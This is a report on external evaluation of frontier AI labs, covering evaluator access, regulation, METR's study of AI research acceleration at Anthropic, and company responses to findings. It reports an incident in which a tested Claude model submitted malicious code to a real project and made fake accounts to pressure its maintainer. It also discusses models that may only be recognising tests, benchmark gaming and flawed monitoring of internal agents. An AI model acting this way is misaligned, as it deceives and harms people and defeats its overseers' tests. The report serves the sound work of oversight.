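Evaluators also have information to keep private. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that an evaluator's independence and results are hard to trust if the evaluator lacks privacy. A developer that can see the test questions could train its next model on them, or change the current one before the test ends.

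A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that neither side can look inside, could keep both the weights and the questions secret. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot of this approach at Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that Anthropic and UK AISI had tried an earlier system, though only with small models not in public use. If an enclave returned only a score, neither side could read the transcripts to check whether the model had cheated or the test had failed. A practical version would need to release at least a sample of the transcripts.

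These security concerns explain limits on weights and filters much better than they explain a three-day test. Short testing windows mostly reflect release schedules. Developers can reasonably object that a model may change during 20 days of testing, leaving evaluators with a different version from the one the public gets. Evaluators could reduce this problem by doing most of the work on an earlier checkpoint and repeating a sample of it on the final model.

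Charnock and colleagues conclude that developers can already provide AL2. That seems right for token probabilities and fine-tuning, which some companies have offered to outsiders before. They are least sure what access companies provide now, because they relied on public records.

### Access is not evidence

More access helps only if evaluators can use what they see to answer a question. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this point and discusses how to make the results of the companies' new commitments useful.

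Suppose a company gives an evaluator ten million transcripts of its internal agents, 500 of which record an attempt to hack a system. If the evaluator reads 1,000 transcripts chosen at random, the chance of finding even one of the attempts is

1 − (1 − 500/10,000,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.05

The evaluator would have to read about 60,000 transcripts for a 95% chance. An AI model can search all ten million, but a report that the evaluator had access to every transcript and found nothing may mean very little unless the evaluator has checked the search with planted examples.

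Cotra objects that nobody has a settled method for measuring misalignment, and this applies even to an evaluator with full access to the company. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training made a model safer or only taught it to do well on the benchmarks.

Apollo proposes that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's specific safety claims and publish the results. This would stop an evaluator from presenting a long visit as evidence in itself. The approach works well for a claim such as "our monitoring covers every internal agent", which a single unmonitored agent would disprove. It is less suited to "our model has no hidden goals", because there is no agreement on what observation would settle the question.

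### Who must let outsiders in

Laws and public commitments determine whether developers have to accept outside evaluation. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring it for the most capable models, California mainly requires disclosure, and the White House's commitments are voluntary.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is outside evaluation required? | Yes for signatories, with exceptions | No | Companies have promised to hire an auditor |
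| Who chooses the evaluator? | The developer, which must explain its choice | The developer, if it uses one | The company |
| What does the evaluator examine? | Systemic risks from the model and how well the safeguards work | Whatever the developer decides | Not set by the December deadlines |
| What becomes public? | A summary, if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks | A summary of the risk assessment and of outsiders' part in it | Not set by the December deadlines |

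The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, which it presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Developers can sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to help show that they comply. Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

Under the Code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test such a model in addition to their own tests, with two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is at least as safe as a suitable reference model whose risks are already well understood. It is also exempt if it searched early enough but found no one qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

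The first exception saves scarce evaluators from repeating work on minor updates. But the developer makes the comparison, so it can exempt a model from outside evaluation based on a judgement that an outsider might have questioned. The second exception could become common if demand for evaluators grows faster than the number of qualified organisations.

The Code requires "appropriate" access, information and time but doesn't define exactly what is appropriate. It treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, far longer than most known testing windows. Charnock and colleagues infer that AL1 is the minimum, but acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation. After release, signatories must also let outside evaluators study the model versions with the fewest safeguards and the reasoning those versions produce. The developer sends its full model report to the EU's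 AI Office, so regulators may see much more than the public.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies its strictest rules to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, though they could comply by stating that none were.

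The law lets developers redact trade secrets and information whose release could endanger security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also relies mainly on published safety plans and incident reports. California came closer to compulsory audits in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026 and publish a redacted version of the report, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

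Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the newest of these arrangements, the White House Accord, on September 29, 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. President Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

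According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies agreed that each has until December 31, 2026 to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is due to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

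The commitment could still give evaluators more work and more access than before, and a company that breaks a public promise to the White House may face political pressure. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor, as the factories in Gujarat did. There is no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could keep its December promise by signing a contract with a firm that has not yet examined a model.

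## Inside and outside answers to the same question

An outside evaluation is most useful if it can correct a developer's beliefs. In a few cases, a developer and an outsider have judged the same thing, so readers can compare their answers. If they disagree because they saw different data, the outsider or the public needs more access. If they disagree because they used different methods, someone can repeat the test with both methods. If they interpret the same evidence differently, more testing may not help, and they need a clearer rule for what evidence would count as a yes.

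### Whether AI had doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic

The best-documented comparison concerns Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which the company last revised in July 2026. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace its whole research staff, or if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would normally improve in two. Anthropic compares the current pace of improvement with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, must also plausibly explain a substantial part of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

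In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. By then Claude was writing a large majority of the code merged into the company's production codebases, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic also had a model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that it did not plan to release. An outsider who tracked only released models would have missed it.

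METR later read the private version of the report, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

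At 1.97 times the old pace, a company makes 23.6 months of progress in a year, about eleven days short of the two years in the threshold. "Less than a factor of 2" is true of that figure, but few readers would guess that it was so close to 2. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July, although METR considered it plausible that it had. The two organisations had the same figures and interpreted them similarly. The larger difference was between what Anthropic told METR and what it told the public.

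### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

On November 5, METR published its review of the August report alongside a broader study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

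METR's main published measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks into one score. If scores rose by *b*₁ points a year before October 2025 and by *b*₂ points a year afterwards, the acceleration is

*a* = *b*₂ / *b*₁

The estimates of *a* vary a good deal:

| Basis | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| A leading indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
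| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing AECI | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI with models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of METR's team | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. That assumption matters because a benchmark index has no natural unit. If an analyst assumes that the hardest tasks are far harder than the rest, solving a few more of them counts as a large gain. Most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the benchmark results cannot show whether the pace has doubled.

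Bot Mutiny gives two possible explanations for the figure of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

Data from unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that these data make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise unchanged pace, as a sceptic could with released models alone. They also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times in an earlier system card to about 1.9. Before METR's study, the outside researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, while Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic's estimate was closer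 to METR's, probably in part because Anthropic had better data.

### How the same numbers can give a yes or a no

METR compared the current pace with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but one part of the threshold refers to the fastest pace Anthropic sustained without much help from AI. If that pace was 20% above the average for METR's period, an acceleration of 1.9 falls to about 1.6.

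It is also hard to tell how much AI contributed to the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current increase, with substantial uncertainty, and that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Suppose Anthropic's pace is now twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2 times the old rate. Anthropic would then be working twice as fast as in the past, but only about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it could today without AI.

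Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the evidence as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra did not work on METR's study or see the redacted material. This reading is reasonable, because Anthropic requires only that automation plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling. Someone who gives more weight to the pace Anthropic would expect without AI could accept the same numbers and conclude that it has not crossed the threshold. More data would resolve that disagreement only if the figure moved well away from two.

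### Faster researchers and faster progress

Estimates of how much AI helps individual researchers are much higher than two, but they answer a different question. In October, Anthropic staff estimated that the company's strongest internal model had sped up their work about twelvefold on average. The estimates came from informal Slack polls using emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

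Cotra explains how a large gain for researchers could produce a much smaller gain in overall progress. Better models come from more training compute and from better algorithms. These two factors multiply, so their growth rates add. If algorithms supplied a share *s* of the old progress and compute keeps growing as before, doubling total progress requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

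*f* = (1 + *s*) / *s*

If *s* is a half, *f* is 3, and if *s* is two-thirds, *f* is 2.5. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. In a simple economic model where labour and experimental computing power matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Labour must then become *f*² times as productive, which is about 6 to 9 times. Cotra allows for a wider range of 4 to 9, then raises the estimate to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

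That is close to the twelvefold gain in the polls, but both numbers are too rough for the agreement to be strong confirmation. The agreement does raise doubts about Anthropic's April estimate that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold gain its staff then reported. If staff are now about 12 times faster and the pace has about doubled, that estimate was roughly three times too high. But other factors may also have contributed to the speed-up, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest.

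Outside evaluators also disagree with each other. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's public statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under standard economic models, this implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. Because the starting figure is public, anyone can repeat the calculation with different assumptions.

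### What readers can check

Readers cannot do the same for much of METR's study, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR, the redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models.

Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is plausible, because a list of what speeds up research would help a competitor. But the same reason would apply to almost any good evidence on this question, so the public may not get that evidence as long as the rule holds.

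Readers can still check the wording of the threshold, the trend among released models, and whether METR's published figures support its conclusion. Those figures are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling, so METR's narrower judgement of a factor of about two relies partly on evidence that readers cannot see. METR also relies partly on such evidence for its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the increase and its finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the bottleneck finding significant.

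METR also disclosed facts that might reduce readers' trust. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers lost an independent answer to an important question, though Anthropic was not reacting to a bad result, because METR had not yet reached a conclusion. A second evaluator with the same access could at least say, without publishing anything confidential, whether it agreed with METR.

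METR's evidence in November was much better than the staff survey that METR had found inadequate in the February risk report, but Anthropic kept most of the best evidence private.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic's answer changed within days of METR's report. On November 2, the company warned in an amended prospectus for investors that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10, it stated in a further amendment that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, Anthropic gave its view that this model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

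Anthropic and METR had now reached similar answers, METR mainly by measuring past progress and Anthropic by relying on a forecast. A forecast has an advantage here because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind them has been done. In the same filings, Anthropic admitted that it had recognised a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

But outsiders have much less to check. Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The material it had redacted from METR's study also included its forecasts for future models. Anthropic could make the forecast testable by publishing an expected range for the next year's AECI scores, or by giving the range to METR if the numbers are too sensitive to publish.

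The answer matters because, at the threshold, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for security threats and for concerning behaviour by people or models. It also plans systematic alignment assessments and more ambitious security research. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

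### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

The second comparison concerns an incident during an outside test by UK AISI in July 2026. Claude Mythos 5, the model being tested, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. The test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. Bot Mutiny reports that UK AISI's investigations have found no evidence of real-world harm.

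In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* and Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*. Neither organisation disputes what the model did. Anthropic called its own model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

UK AISI tested one possible explanation, that the model had mistaken a real target for part of a simulation. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. This did not lower the rate of attacks, although when asked separately, the model often said that such an attack would be harmful. The result is evidence against an innocent misunderstanding but does not rule one out, because the model may not have believed what it was told. If the model did believe it, the finding is more worrying, because the model could recognise the harm and attacked anyway.

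Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may therefore have become safer, or only better at recognising the test. Neither UK AISI's independence nor Anthropic's knowledge of its own models resolves this ambiguity. Apollo's results for GPT-6 Astra are ambiguous in the same way.

The accounts therefore differ mainly in method. UK AISI changed the conditions to try to find the cause of the behaviour, while Anthropic described the kind of failure it was. Neither organisation was disinterested. Anthropic had made the model, and UK AISI had run the test that reached a real person, so it had its own reason to hope that no harm had resulted. An organisation with no part in the test would be better placed to judge whether the test's setup was reasonable.

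The attack rate also does not apply directly to the public product, which has safeguards. But a developer's staff may use models with fewer safeguards inside the company, where the same behaviour could do damage.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Each relaxed some of its external safeguards for the tests, and they published their findings at the same time in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

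Both companies reported some results that favoured their rival. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models overall, though GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at putting a developer's instructions ahead of a user's conflicting ones, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini.

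Each company had had time to tune its own models to its tests, but not its rival's models, so the methods were not neutral. This makes o3's good result on Anthropic's tests more convincing than the same result on OpenAI's tests would have been. A poor result for a rival's model may also partly reflect an unfamiliar test.

The clearest disagreement was over how to interpret a result. On factual questions without web search, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models answered far more often and made more mistakes. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 24 right, while another answers 90 and gets 50 right. If each wrong answer cancels out *c* right ones, their scores are

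24 − 6*c* and 50 − 40*c*

The cautious model is better if *c*, the penalty for errors, is above about 0.76. A student looking for ideas might accept a lower penalty, but a doctor would want a much higher one. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the right balance was probably between the two companies' approaches.

Neither company had privileged data about the other, so the exercise could show how the models behaved but not what their developers knew about them. Competitors can also revoke each other's access. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken Anthropic's terms of service. Zaremba said the two events were unrelated.

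### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

Even a correct outside finding may have little effect if the developer ignores it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, is the most systematic attempt so far to measure how companies respond. Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They selected a subset of the findings and searched for public responses to them.

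| Step | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports | 449 |
| Distinct findings in them | 1,120 |
| Adverse test results about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Of these, findings that met criteria for significant risk set in advance | 179 |
| Of these, findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 |

The remaining 154 findings, or 86%, had no such response. The researchers counted a response only if the company had publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. They used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what might be a hazard, so a company cannot easily dismiss the whole list as irrelevant to its policies.

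This definition makes responses easier to verify but misses some real ones. A company might retrain its next model to fix a fault without mentioning who found it. It might keep a new safeguard secret so that attackers cannot study it. It might also have fixed the problem before the evaluator published. A correction to a risk report would not count as a mitigation, even if it followed from an outsider's criticism. Anthropic's decision on its research threshold came five days after METR's assessment, but readers cannot tell from the reason Anthropic gave whether METR influenced the decision.

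If companies act on a share *A* of the findings, and document a share *D* of those actions clearly enough to count, the share with a recorded response is

*R* = *A* × *D*

Here *R* is 25/179, or about 14%. If companies document half of what they do, they acted on about 28% of the findings; if they document only a fifth, about 70%. The public record is compatible with both widespread neglect and a fairly conscientious industry that rarely gives credit. It is strong evidence only that outsiders usually cannot tell which is true.

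Some findings may also have needed no response, for example if they were wrong or concerned a model the company had already withdrawn. Companies had little time to respond to findings from the last months of the study. The opposite error is possible too, because a company can announce a fix that does not work. METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

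Governments did little to make up for the companies' silence. The researchers documented an effect on policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action. They compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for access, response, repair and follow-up.

The US National Transportation Safety Board cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for any refusal. If AI developers had the same duty, they could still reject an evaluator's finding, but they would break the rules by not replying.
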